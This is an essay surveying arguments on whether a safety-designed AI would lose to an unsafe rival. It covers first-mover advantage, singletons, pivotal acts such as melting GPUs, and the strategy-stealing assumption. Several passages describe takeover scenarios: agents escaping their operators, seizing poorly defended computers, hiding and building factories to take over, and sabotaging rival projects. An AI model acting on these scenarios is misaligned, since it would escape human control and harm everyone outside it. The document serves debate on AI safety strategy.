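# Could a safe AI be outmatched by an unsafe one?

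## What the question is and where it came from

A Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence whose goals are good for humanity and stay good as the system becomes more capable. The American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term. An unfriendly AI is one whose goals or behaviour are not good for humanity, whether through neglect, accident or intent. Most of the literature is about how to build a Friendly AI. A separate question is whether a powerful AI that one group builds with great care would lose to one that another group builds with no safety design.

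A safe AI might be outmatched because its scruples rule out some options. An unsafe AI could do nearly anything a safe one would do, and it could also lie, steal computing power, threaten civilians or release a pathogen. But contestants with a handicap often win because they started earlier or have more resources.

From about 2015, researchers mostly switched from writing about "Friendly AI" to writing about alignment. An AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want. "Safe AI" is a looser term for any system whose makers built safety into the design.

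### Early treatments

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) explains at near-book length how one might design a benevolent AI. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published it. The long list of frequently asked questions in an appendix does not include whether a Friendly AI would lose to an unfriendly one. Yudkowsky addressed that question indirectly, in passages about other topics.

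The most vivid of these is about Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which minds live in many independent communities called polises, each on its own hardware. Yudkowsky supposed that every new AI became the operating system of its own polis, and asked how long such a world would last. Most of the AIs would be good, and a few would be evil but keep to themselves. Sooner or later, one would be evil and aggressive, and it would swallow everyone in the Solar System who was not already behind the defences of an existing superintelligence. He compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades comes up. He left open whether attack beats defence at the limit of technology ("It could go either way"). Strong defences did not reassure him, because they would also protect a polis whose rulers tortured its inhabitants. He thought the most likely solution was a single AI, the "Sysop", that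 ran underneath everything in the Solar System and stepped in when anyone tried to build such a polis. The Friendly AI would then never have to fight an equal, because none would get started.

Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the subject in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He described a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of intelligence. He also considered a world with many AIs, in which humanity could choose its allies if human institutions could reliably tell Friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and give the Friendly ones power that people could take back.

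The Daily Omnivore's *Friendly AI* (2011), a short encyclopedia-style entry, lists five requirements for an effective Friendly AI: friendliness, passing that friendliness on to its offspring, intelligence, self-improvement, and first-mover advantage. Part of the stated purpose is to protect against unfriendly AIs "arising from whatever source". A designer can at least try to build the first four into the machine, but being first depends on what everybody else is doing. The entry cites no source for the list, and Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*, in a version from 2014 or later that shares several passages with the entry, has no such list. The five requirements are better read as a record of what enthusiasts took for granted than as an argument.

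An argument did appear soon after, in reply to the common suggestion that a dangerous AI could be kept locked up, with no access to the internet. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, answered that this might only delay the danger. If one team has built and confined a superintelligence, other teams are probably not far behind and may be less cautious, and governments that want the advantage for themselves have reason to put speed before safety. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* gives the same reply, describing other laboratories or even independent programmers as "only weeks or decades away" from a second superintelligence, then a third and a fourth. This very wide range matters a good deal, because a safe AI with decades to prepare is in a different position from one with a few weeks.

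### Three different contests

People who disagree about whether safe AI would lose are often thinking of different contests.

One contest the question can refer to is the race to build a powerful AI first. Companies, states and research groups compete in this race, and the outcome depends on time, money and talent. The finished systems never compete directly, or do so only after the race is over.

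Another is open conflict between two existing systems. One tries to disable the other or seize what it controls by breaking into computers, using weapons or manipulating people. The outcome depends on what each system is able and willing to do, and on whether attacking is easier than defending.

Safe and unsafe AIs might also compete for resources over the long run, possibly without violence. Systems earn, invest and copy themselves, and the one that turns its gains into further growth fastest ends up with most of the computers, energy and matter. Yudkowsky touched on this in a footnote about copying among humans who had become software. If society divided the Solar System afresh every time a new mind appeared, humanity could clone itself into poverty within seconds. He proposed fixing everyone's property at the start and requiring a minimum living allowance before anyone could create a new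 citizen. Such rules need an enforcer, and a contest between a safe and an unsafe AI may not have one.

A system can win one of these contests and lose another. A careful laboratory might finish first but keep its AI off the networks it would need to defend, and the AI could then lose to an attack from a rival released a month later. A developer might lose the race by a year but still own ten times as many data centres as the winner when a conflict begins. An AI that no attacker can dislodge might still become irrelevant if it spends its income on human welfare while its rival reinvests everything. However, a large enough win in the race could prevent the other two contests from taking place.

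### Which safe AI, and which rival

"Safe AI" covers at least three kinds of system, and they do not have the same weak points.

Yudkowsky had in mind an AI that acts on good values of its own, like Gandhi, who could have chosen to do evil but did not want to. He thought a mature Friendly AI should accept no request from its programmers that it would refuse from any other human. If only humans are corruptible by power, he saw no good reason for such an AI not to race at full speed towards superintelligence and as much material power as it could get. It would not have to wait for anyone, so its disadvantage against an unsafe AI would come from the things it refuses to do.

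A corrigible AI, by contrast, accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. This puts it at a disadvantage because people are slow. *Creating Friendly AI* contains an early example, a safeguard called controlled ascent, for an AI that is improving itself before its programmers fully trust it. The AI counts its own improvements. If it makes more than 50,000 with no programmer watching, it stops working on its long-term growth and calls the programmers. If growth continues past 51,000 anyway, it goes into stasis until they arrive. An unsafe rival can keep improving while it waits. Yudkowsky recognized this and wrote that a controlled ascent must be fast enough that a project that ignores safety doesn't gain a significant speed advantage. An enemy can also deceive or threaten a corrigible AI's overseers, who are easier targets than the AI itself.

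Companies that sell AI models today first train a general-purpose model, then train it further to follow rules about what it may help with. These rules are blunt, which handicaps the model whether or not it has values in Yudkowsky's sense. A rule against writing code for breaking into computers may stop the model from helping a defender who wants that code to test a hospital's network. The model's safety also depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can retrain the model.

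The rivals vary just as much. The simplest case is a developer who wanted a safe system but took too little care, or did not know that care was needed. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, thinks the first general AI is unlikely to be Friendly, partly because a program might become self-aware without anyone having planned it.

Other developers would build unsafe AI knowingly. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *SIAI critique*, expected the strongest AIs to belong to wealthy organisations, and thought that only government regulation backed by a public movement could make those organisations protect the interests of all humans. Yudkowsky distrusted regulation, and thought an outright ban would fail because cheaper computers would spread the ability to build AI to noncompliant nations, then to noncompliant factions, then to "a lone hacker in a basement".

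Someone working alone can now make an unsafe AI by modifying an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, which lets anyone run it and alter or remove its safety training. The modified model has roughly the skills of the safe original without its refusals. An unsafe AI could also start out as an ordinary product. An agent, meaning an AI that carries out tasks on its own, might escape its operators' control and keep running unsupervised.

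A rival's resources depend largely on its origin. A careless company has its data centres and perhaps the best model in the world. A hobbyist running a model stripped of its safeguards has one machine, although there may be thousands of these hobbyists. An escaped agent starts with whatever it can steal or earn.

### The alignment tax and the value handicap

Safety can cost a system something in two quite different ways, and the arguments go wrong when people run them together.

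The alignment tax is the time, money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Programmers' time is one example. Yudkowsky predicted that even a rushed project would spend at least ten times fewer programmer-hours on friendliness than on the rest of the AI. If the rest took 100,000 hours, friendliness would add 10,000 at most. He expected differences in funding and researchers' ability to far outweigh a gap of that size. He made one exception. If computing power became so plentiful that developers could breed an AI by directed evolution instead of designing it, friendliness would take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that "cheated" would finish ahead of the others. He thought humanity might survive that with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. He based these forecasts on his own theory, long before anyone had a system to test them on.

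A value handicap is a disadvantage that comes from what a system cares about or refuses to do, and it remains even when aligning the system requires no extra resources. Yudkowsky wrote that a Friendly AI employed in nanotechnology could work enthusiastically on defences while flatly refusing to develop weapons, though he did not conclude that this would put it at a disadvantage. Even if giving the AI this character took no extra time and it thought as fast as any rival, it would still lack the rival's weapons. Better engineering can shrink an alignment tax, perhaps to zero, but removing a value handicap would mean changing the system's values, which were the reason for building it.

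### The second system problem

In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight starts by assuming that superhuman AI is dangerous by default, but that people who are careful enough can build a safe one. Suppose you solve the enormously hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone or build another AI that could. Your neighbour sees how well it works and decides to have one too, but skips the safety part, and everyone dies. Your success does nothing to prevent this, so if AI is dangerous by default, somebody must also make sure that nobody ever builds an unsafe one anywhere.

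Governments could try to do that without the safe AI's help, by regulating AI development, keeping the research secret, restricting access to hardware or watching everybody. dynomight grants that such measures might work, but points out that they have little to do with alignment and may be harder than alignment itself.

One could also try to limit the damage any single AI can do, as a country might scatter its cities for fear of nuclear bombs. The blogger calculates that at the average population density of the continental United States, the heavy-damage zone of the largest American warhead would contain about 1,200 people. But unlike a bomb, a clever adversary can adapt to such defenses. If humanity split into isolated groups of five million to stop an engineered virus, the AI could make a virus that birds carry.

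That leaves a guardian, an AI that harms no one and also protects people from dangerous AIs that come later. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already proposed an "AI Nanny", which, as Wikipedia describes it, would have mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers, and would hold back unfriendly AIs until someone had solved the safety problems. But dynomight adds that many of the usual ways to make an AI safe also make it a bad guardian. If its makers limit its capabilities, an unlimited rival outsmarts it. A "genie", which only follows orders, loses to an AI that pursues goals on its own. An "oracle", which only answers questions, cannot act against anyone. A guardian in a box, with restricted access to the world, cannot stop a rival from stealing nuclear launch codes.

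So the makers let the guardian out. They give it control of the weapons and let it monitor the biosphere and release countermeasures against a plague. They keep it aligned by another method, such as supervision by a weaker AI or a design whose workings humans can inspect. Even if all this succeeds, dynomight sees the same difficulty. If the method makes the guardian slower, less intelligent, less informed or narrower in what it can do, it still loses to an AI built without the method.

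Three hopes are left. The makers can tell the guardian to stop anyone else from building new AIs, by whatever means necessary. They can hope that the guardian, having come first, keeps its lead over every later AI. Or they can hope that making an AI safe doesn't make it less effective. In dynomight's exact version of this last hope, the most effective possible safe AI is as capable as the most effective of all possible AIs. It can't be more capable, because safe AIs are a subset of all AIs. But this compares ideal systems. Any real contest would be between two particular AIs with different starting dates and resources, and the one with the weaker design could still have the advantage.

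The main positions on whether a safe AI would be outmatched grow out of these hopes. Some people think a safe AI wins by coming first, either because the guardian stops its rivals or because its lead lasts. Others think it doesn't need to come first as long as safe systems and the people behind them hold most of the world's resources. The central premise of this view is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which says that humans can match any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence. The assumption needs something close to the hope that making an AI safe doesn't make it less effective. The third position rejects that hope and holds that an unsafe AI can use strategies that a safe one cannot copy and still be safe.

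## The case that a safe AI wins by coming first

People who think a safe AI would win by coming first expect it never to face an unsafe AI of equal strength, so they don't have to believe it would beat one.

### From first mover to singleton

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter sorts plans for surviving AI by how many people must cooperate. One well-funded team can carry out a local strategy. A majoritarian strategy, such as a law on AI safety, needs most people's cooperation and works only if the few who refuse cannot cause a global catastrophe. A unanimous strategy needs everyone's cooperation, which Yudkowsky considered impossible. If one unsafe AI could wreck the world no matter how many safe ones already existed, only a unanimous strategy would work.

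A first-mover effect would remove this difficulty. If the first mind past some threshold determines what happens afterwards, somebody has to get Friendly AI right only once, but on the first try and before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky cited the human species as a precedent. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, but humans crossed the threshold a little earlier and ended up with all the technology.

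He thought an AI might pull ahead in days. In his example, an AI works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made ones by courier, and about a week later has the beginnings of molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. He presented this as his guess at what a much smarter mind might do. Programs such as AlphaFold have since become very good at predicting protein structures, and no such nanotechnology has followed. However, AlphaFold is a narrow tool with no goals.

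The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He called the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it the takeoff, and asked whether one project could come out of it with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. According to Grace's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), his answer depends on how the gap between projects compares with the length of the takeoff. Leading projects in the past have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a takeoff lasts weeks, the leader can finish before the runner-up begins, but if it lasts a decade, several projects will be going through it together.

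A project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom allowed that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and thought a good one might solve coordination problems that many independent powers could not. LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of this debate, has an entry on singletons that mentions both an unfriendly AI and a Friendly AI that prevents further unfriendly ones as possible singletons.

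### The argument in four premises

The case for a safe first mover needs all of the following:

1. Takeoff is fast.
2. The leading project's advantage grows during takeoff.
3. The leading AI, or whoever controls it, is able and willing to stop every other project from producing a rival.
4. The leading AI is safe.

If these hold, no unsafe AI ever becomes strong enough to be worth fighting.

One reason to expect a fast takeoff is the "intelligence explosion", which the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. Good thought that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, and would then find further improvements to make, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser and Bostrom add that there may be a computing overhang. If the software for general intelligence is very hard to write,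 computers may be cheap and plentiful by the time somebody writes it. Copies of the first human-level AI could then outnumber people almost at once.

How fast a mind can improve itself depends on how much intelligence it gains from the intelligence it puts in. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated this as a set of open questions, although in 2008 he had thought sharp jumps more likely than not. If takeoff is slow, the safe AI will have rivals of about its own strength. Yudkowsky's plan for a slow takeoff was to switch to making sure that most AIs were Friendly, and he thought the technical work done for the harder case would still be useful.

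The argument also assumes that the lead will grow, which a head start alone does not guarantee. Suppose two projects each double their AI's capability every 30 days, and one is ten days ahead. The leader's AI will always be about 26 per cent more capable than the other. Now suppose the first doubling takes 30 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. After 59 days the leader's AI has doubled five times, while the follower's, ten days behind, has doubled only twice. Bostrom had this kind of acceleration in mind when he argued that a project could start its takeoff before the leader had finished and still end up far behind. Without acceleration, or some way for the leader to hold the others back, coming first gives a modest advantage, about the same as a company gets from having a slightly better product.

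A leader that can't or won't stop the others only postpones the contest. Yudkowsky wrote that AIs whose builders deliberately cap their abilities "cancel out of the equation" if they cannot defeat uncapped ones or prevent people from building them. A careful team could finish years ahead without changing the outcome. Stopping every rival project may also take more ability than destroying humanity does, so a safe AI could be the first to pass the dangerous level and still be too weak to keep others from reaching it.

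If only the last premise fails, the leader is an unsafe AI, and it has every protection a safe leader would have had.

### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single action that stops others from building dangerous AI. The usual example is an AI releasing microscopic machines that melt all the GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on. This would stop anyone else from finishing an AI, and it wouldn't require the AI to kill or govern anyone.

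A commenter on Seth Herd's essay about order-following AI pointed out that people use the term for two goals of very different difficulty. One is to gain control over the world forever, and the other is only to keep any other AI from gaining such control for the foreseeable future. The second leaves much more room for ordinary life. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Sebastian Hagen imagined a singleton that let human affairs continue as before and blocked only existential catastrophes. It could let other AIs exist as long as it limited their power. If someone started a secret project to build an unsafe AI, the singleton could sabotage the hardware without attacking any people.

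A safe AI has to carry out its pivotal act without doing terrible harm. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz raises the same problem for states. American advocates of racing to build powerful AI want an advantage that would let their country impose its will on others without doing morally unacceptable harm. But the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not get the outcomes it wanted. Mateusz also mentions the few dozen to few hundred people of North Sentinel Island, who have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is a weak comparison, as Mateusz partly concedes, because outsiders have little to gain there. Still, being far stronger than others does not guarantee being able to impose your will on them at an acceptable level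 of harm, and this limits a safe AI more than an unsafe one. An AI may be able to wreck civilisation without being able to reshape it gently. At that point an unsafe AI can eliminate its competition, while a safe one has to keep improving until it finds a method it is willing to use.

According to Grace, Bostrom thought that human leaders who gained a decisive strategic advantage would be less likely than a superintelligence to form a singleton, partly because they would be more averse to risk. A government offered an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably refuse, but an AI that cared only about the expected result might accept. This seems right about a reckless AI, but a safe AI would presumably refuse too, so its makers can't count on it to act as boldly.

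### Hanson's objection: no project pulls away

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a growing lead in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He begins with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, continue improving the tools until its costs are tiny, and then suddenly take over most industries. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a small chance of working.

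He then describes Douglas Engelbart, who came close to trying it. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and networked documents. If a few deep insights and a loop of self-improvement were enough to leave everyone behind, this team should have done it. Instead Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have helped them much. Useful tools also require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

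Hanson also said that the best competitor wins by more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and by less when competitors buy from one another, share standards or can see what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and expected the same in future. He recalled no case from his nine years as an AI researcher in which choosing one reasonable overall design over another had made a huge difference, and said that getting a lot of details right mattered more.

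Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added several. He relied most on recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. In his view, recursivity and the curve of self-improvement explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. He also thought that AI projects with conflicting values would be less likely to share their work than Engelbart was to share the mouse with fellow scientists, and that an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs should build on their gains any more than human teams with good tools do.

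The Engelbart case is good evidence about tools that people use. His software made his colleagues more productive, but they still did the designing, at human speed and in human numbers. An AI that did all the designing might behave differently, and we can't learn from the 1968 demonstration whether it would. Hanson's argument is stronger for the period before AI does all the designing. As long as most of an AI's improvement comes from human researchers and published work, its rivals benefit from the same sources. Leaks also spread methods for making AI safe, so if no project gets far ahead, there might at least be many safe AIs.

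Paul Christiano quantified the objection in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. New technologies usually spread, and small groups usually sell what they invent because it is worth more in wide use. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. With a thousandfold increase, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He considered the necessary increase conceivable but unlikely.

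A commenter, diegocaleiro, answered that a project doesn't need half the world economy if it can control the right part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or if it can steal faster than others produce. Another, Joshua Fox, pointed to Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for his forecasts of AI progress, replied that an AI could find human allies too. Christiano doubted that theft would work well, because AI seemed better suited to production than to war, and governments seemed more likely to seize a rich AI firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs. That reply applies to a firm that governments can still reach. It is weaker against an AI that has escaped from its owners, but such an AI is a poor candidate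 for the safe first mover.

### Herd's objection: nobody gives the order

Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, grants that people will probably manage to align the first very capable AIs. He expects these AIs to follow the orders of particular people, because those who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to humanity's average, and because an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build than one with good values of its own. So the safe AI will stop its rivals only if someone tells it to.

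Herd doubts that anyone will. If takeoff is fairly slow, the AI won't have anything like chip-melting machines when the decision comes up. It would have to break into rival projects' computers to sabotage them, then monitor the world closely to prevent new ones. This could fail or escalate into nuclear war. The people in charge may also lose their nerve, since taking over the world is, as Herd says, "not for the faint of heart". Governments are bolder, but their attempts are also more likely to start a war.

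The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for several years after 1945 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about whether it could have. Fox thought that attacks on Soviet cities might have won the United States world domination. Another commenter, Lumifer, replied that the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its army and industry to Germany. American leaders chose not to attack, which is some support for Herd.

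Without a pivotal act, AIs that can improve themselves spread to more and more owners. Herd argues that one owner will eventually tell an AI to hide, build its own automated factories, become more intelligent and take over. He compares the situation to a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a growing number of players, in which each player does better by betraying the others. Whoever attacks first and holds nothing back probably wins. Every AI in this scenario may be perfectly aligned with its owner, but the one that wins is unsafe for everybody else because of what its owner ordered.

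One reader thought the two halves of the story contradicted each other. If the first to attack wins, the attack is a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be very hard. If they are hard, the winner of an attack can't prevent the next AI either. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult, bloody and dangerous. Leaders may therefore put it off until only a bloodier version is available, and the worst of them may be the one who goes ahead. I think this resolves the contradiction, but it means the danger comes from delay rather than a lasting inability to act.

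Other readers doubted that attackers have so large an advantage, or expected superhuman advisers to warn their owners away from a war that all of them would lose. Herd came to think that people could survive for a while with a handful of such AIs under a few governments. His remaining hope is a pivotal act by agreement, in which the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AI see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits so that other governments accept it. Their AI would enforce the ban with as little force as possible. The objection does not apply to Yudkowsky's kind of Friendly AI, which acts on its own values without needing orders, but Herd thinks the people with the money are unlikely to build one.

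### Rivals who strike first

Rivals who believe the first-mover argument have a reason to attack the leader before it finishes. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the argument to countries in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage", and wanted the democracies to have it before China. Mateusz notes that a plan like this can look good for a country until you consider how other countries would respond. China might launch a pre-emptive military strike if it expected the United States to be on the verge of a decisive strategic advantage. Herd similarly argues that foreign powers have little choice but to race if the leader's intentions are hostile, so any call to race should come with a promise to share the gains with the whole world.

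One reply is that nearly every useful technology gives its owner some advantage, so a state that treats every advantage as aggression will always have an excuse for war. That seems fair for ordinary competition, but less so for a project whose stated purpose is to make all later competition impossible. The project's leaders may sincerely intend to use their AI only to block unsafe ones, but a foreign government cannot check this, and after the takeoff it would be too late to object.

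Secrecy could protect the leading project. Bostrom expected great powers to monitor or take over the projects involved if they saw an intelligence explosion coming. Small projects designed to be secret from the start might escape notice, but very large ones would be easy to watch, so the project with the most computing power, otherwise the likeliest to lead, is also the easiest target. The first-mover argument depends on the leader surviving long enough to become invulnerable, and a slower takeoff gives its enemies more time to act.

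### Sparrow's objection: a friendly master is still a master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that a Friendly AI's victory would be a disaster, though he doesn't dispute that it could win. He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. A dog whose kind owner gives it the run of the house is still dominated, because the owner could restrict it at any time.

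Sparrow concludes that a superintelligence would dominate us however well it treated us. Laws can interfere with people's lives without dominating them, but only because citizens can challenge a government and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a singleton that can defeat every threat to its supremacy.

In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky said that a mind more powerful than any other can still be Friendly if it doesn't kill people or tell them what to do. Sparrow would answer that an AI dominates us if it could do these things, even if it never does. A better reply to Sparrow is that designers might guarantee that a Friendly AI never wants to act against us. Sparrow admits that such a guarantee tests the limits of republican intuitions, but he still thinks we would be unfree if the AI could harm us if it wanted to. Designers would have to make it impossible for the AI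 ever to want to, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake in its idea of our interests.

Sparrow proposes stopping research that might lead to superintelligence. If everyone could be made to stop, nobody would need a guardian AI. If they can't, the choice may be between a kind master and an unkind one, and his argument gives no reason to prefer the unkind one. It does count against a permanent singleton, the more ambitious kind of pivotal act, because an AI that blocked dangerous projects for a few decades and then gave up its power would dominate people for less time.

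### Who gets there first

The first three premises apply equally to any AI that comes first, including one whose makers ignored safety. Muehlhauser and Bostrom think commercial pressure and scientific curiosity, as well as rivalry between governments, push developers to put speed first. They quote Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, as saying that people who see something "technically sweet" go ahead with it and argue about what to do with it afterwards. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, constrained only by money and physical limits.

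A fast takeoff makes this worse. Suppose a careful team is five months ahead of a careless one but needs six months of extra work to make its AI safe. If takeoff is slow, the careful team finishes a month after the careless one and still has time to catch up. If takeoff lasts a week, the careless team's AI has been in charge for about three weeks by the time the safe AI is ready, and it has strong reason to stop anyone from switching the safe AI on.

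## The case that safe AI wins if it holds most of the resources

If takeoff is slow, safe and unsafe AIs may have to coexist because none gets far enough ahead to shut out the others. The outcome could then depend on how much each side owns. Suppose safe AIs and the people behind them start with most of the computers, factories, land and money. They can do whatever an unsafe AI does to become more powerful, and on a larger scale, so they should keep at least their starting share.

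### Copying the other side

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proved a version of this claim in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her game, many players each choose an action, and each then receives a share of a prize. The shares depend on everyone's actions and on an unknown fact about the world, *x*. No share is negative and the shares add up to 1, so one player can gain only what others lose. The game is also symmetric, meaning that if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares too, so no player starts with an advantage.

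Suppose a minority coalition contains one in every *k* players and chooses its members' actions using some policy, possibly a random one. The majority can divide itself into *k* − 1 groups of the same size as the minority. Each group follows the minority's policy but makes its own random choices. By symmetry, every group can expect the same share as the minority. There are *k* groups including the minority, so the minority can expect 1/*k* of the prize and the majority can expect the rest. If *k* is 100, the majority has 99 per cent of the players and can expect 99 per cent of the prize.

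This works for any *x*, because if the minority has guessed right about the world, so have its copies. Taylor wanted to know how an AI without good prior beliefs could compete, and she considered the theorem good news if a large majority of powerful AIs share human values.

The guarantee is weaker for smaller majorities. A coalition with 60 per cent of the players can form only one group as big as a rival with 40 per cent, so the theorem guarantees it only half the prize. A commenter pointed out that no better guarantee is possible. For example, suppose five players each pick a number from a very long list, and only numbers picked by exactly two players win anything. A coalition of three can make only one pair, the same as a coalition of two, so the two sides will nearly always split the prize equally.

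A minority has no guarantee. Suppose 100 players each pick a number from 1 to 1,000, and everyone who picked the most popular number shares the prize. If 51 of them secretly agree on a random number, each of the other 49 has one chance in a thousand of matching it. Together the 49 can expect less than a thousandth of the prize.

That trick depends on 51 players keeping a secret, and Taylor thought a small coalition could spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. Copying doesn't have this weakness, because the groups choose independently, so each group only has to keep secrets as well as the minority does.

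However, the majority has to know the minority's policy. Taylor called this a major problem outside the model, where the best way to gain resources depends on where you are and what you already have. For example, a plan to buy the mine next door is no use to someone on another continent. The majority needs to copy the minority's general method of choosing a plan to suit its circumstances, and Taylor didn't know how to infer that method from the minority's behaviour.

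### Christiano's assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano applied the theorem to the future of the world. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control 99 per cent. If the humans form 99 groups that each acquire influence as effectively as the AI does, they should end up with 99 per cent of the influence.

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some two-player games, one can prove that the second player has no sure way to win, because the first player could have used the same strategy. Christiano's exact assumption is that for any strategy the AI uses, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

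Flexible influence means resources and power that people can decide how to use later. Unlike an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, people have not yet worked out what they want in the long run. The assumption implies that they can put off the decision without falling behind, because energy, computers and money are useful for almost any purpose.

Christiano thinks this is plausible because people's preferences now shape the world mainly through the resources they control. An aligned AI could run the same business as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different account. He also thinks our decisions hardly affect the total resources available. Reaching the stars a few decades sooner would make little difference because astronomical events take place over millions of millennia. If so, what matters most is how the resources are divided, as in Taylor's game.

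A majority can copy a minority's strategies, but the reverse is often impossible because some strategies work only for a majority. For example, people often prefer to do business with those who share their values. If 99 people in 100 share the same values, they can do this and still have a whole economy to trade with, but the remaining person would find almost no partners.

Even a majority can't copy every strategy. Christiano imagines a parliament whose obscure rules allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values. The losing side can't use the same manoeuvres, so it needs the option of setting up a different parliament. He lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail and concludes that it isn't strictly true, but he thinks it is close enough to be a sensible starting point.

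Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime participant in these debates, objected to the word "assumption" because he thought Christiano was proposing a goal, which was to make humans able to match an unaligned AI's strategies. If that is too hard, or wouldn't lead to a good future, Dai argued, it would make more sense to seek a lead big enough to prevent unaligned AIs, or to get governments to work together to prevent them. Christiano agreed that the goal needed a better name.

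### Equal skill and a fixed prize

To copy the unaligned AI's strategy, the 99 groups need aligned AIs that are about as capable. They won't have them if people know how to build capable AIs but not how to align them. Christiano considered this the most important way the assumption could fail.

A modest gap in skill matters much less. Suppose safety makes aligned AIs 10 per cent less effective at turning resources into influence, and this loss occurs only once. Starting with 99 per cent of the resources, they would still end up with about 98.9 per cent of the influence. If each side started with half the resources, the aligned AIs would end up with about 47 per cent of the influence.

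Christiano's argument gives more reason to think that humans with aligned AI could keep 99 per cent of resources than that they would get them in the first place. The AI researcher Rohin Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and weren't fighting each other would probably keep at least that much. But he usually worried about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the AIs anyway, and there he expected the unaligned AIs to get most of the resources. He could imagine humans holding 99 per cent if takeoff was gradual, people had mostly solved alignment, and a few unaligned AIs appeared through accident or malice.

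Taylor's theorem also requires a prize of fixed size. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Dai uses a small game to show what can happen when the size isn't fixed. Two players, A and B, each assign a value of 3 to winning and 0 to a disaster in which both lose. A values a victory for B at 2, while B values a victory for A at 0.

A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives A a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If A passes, B gets the same three options, but the button now gives B the 60 per cent chance of winning. If both pass, they toss a coin.

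Given the chance, B would press the button, because 60 per cent of 3 is 1.8 and the coin toss is worth only 1.5. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 60 per cent of 2, or 1.2, to A. Pressing the button is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders at once. B wins everything without taking any risk, although A had the same moves and went first. A has more to lose from a disaster, because it gets something it values even if B wins. An AI that cares about the world as a whole may often be in A's position.

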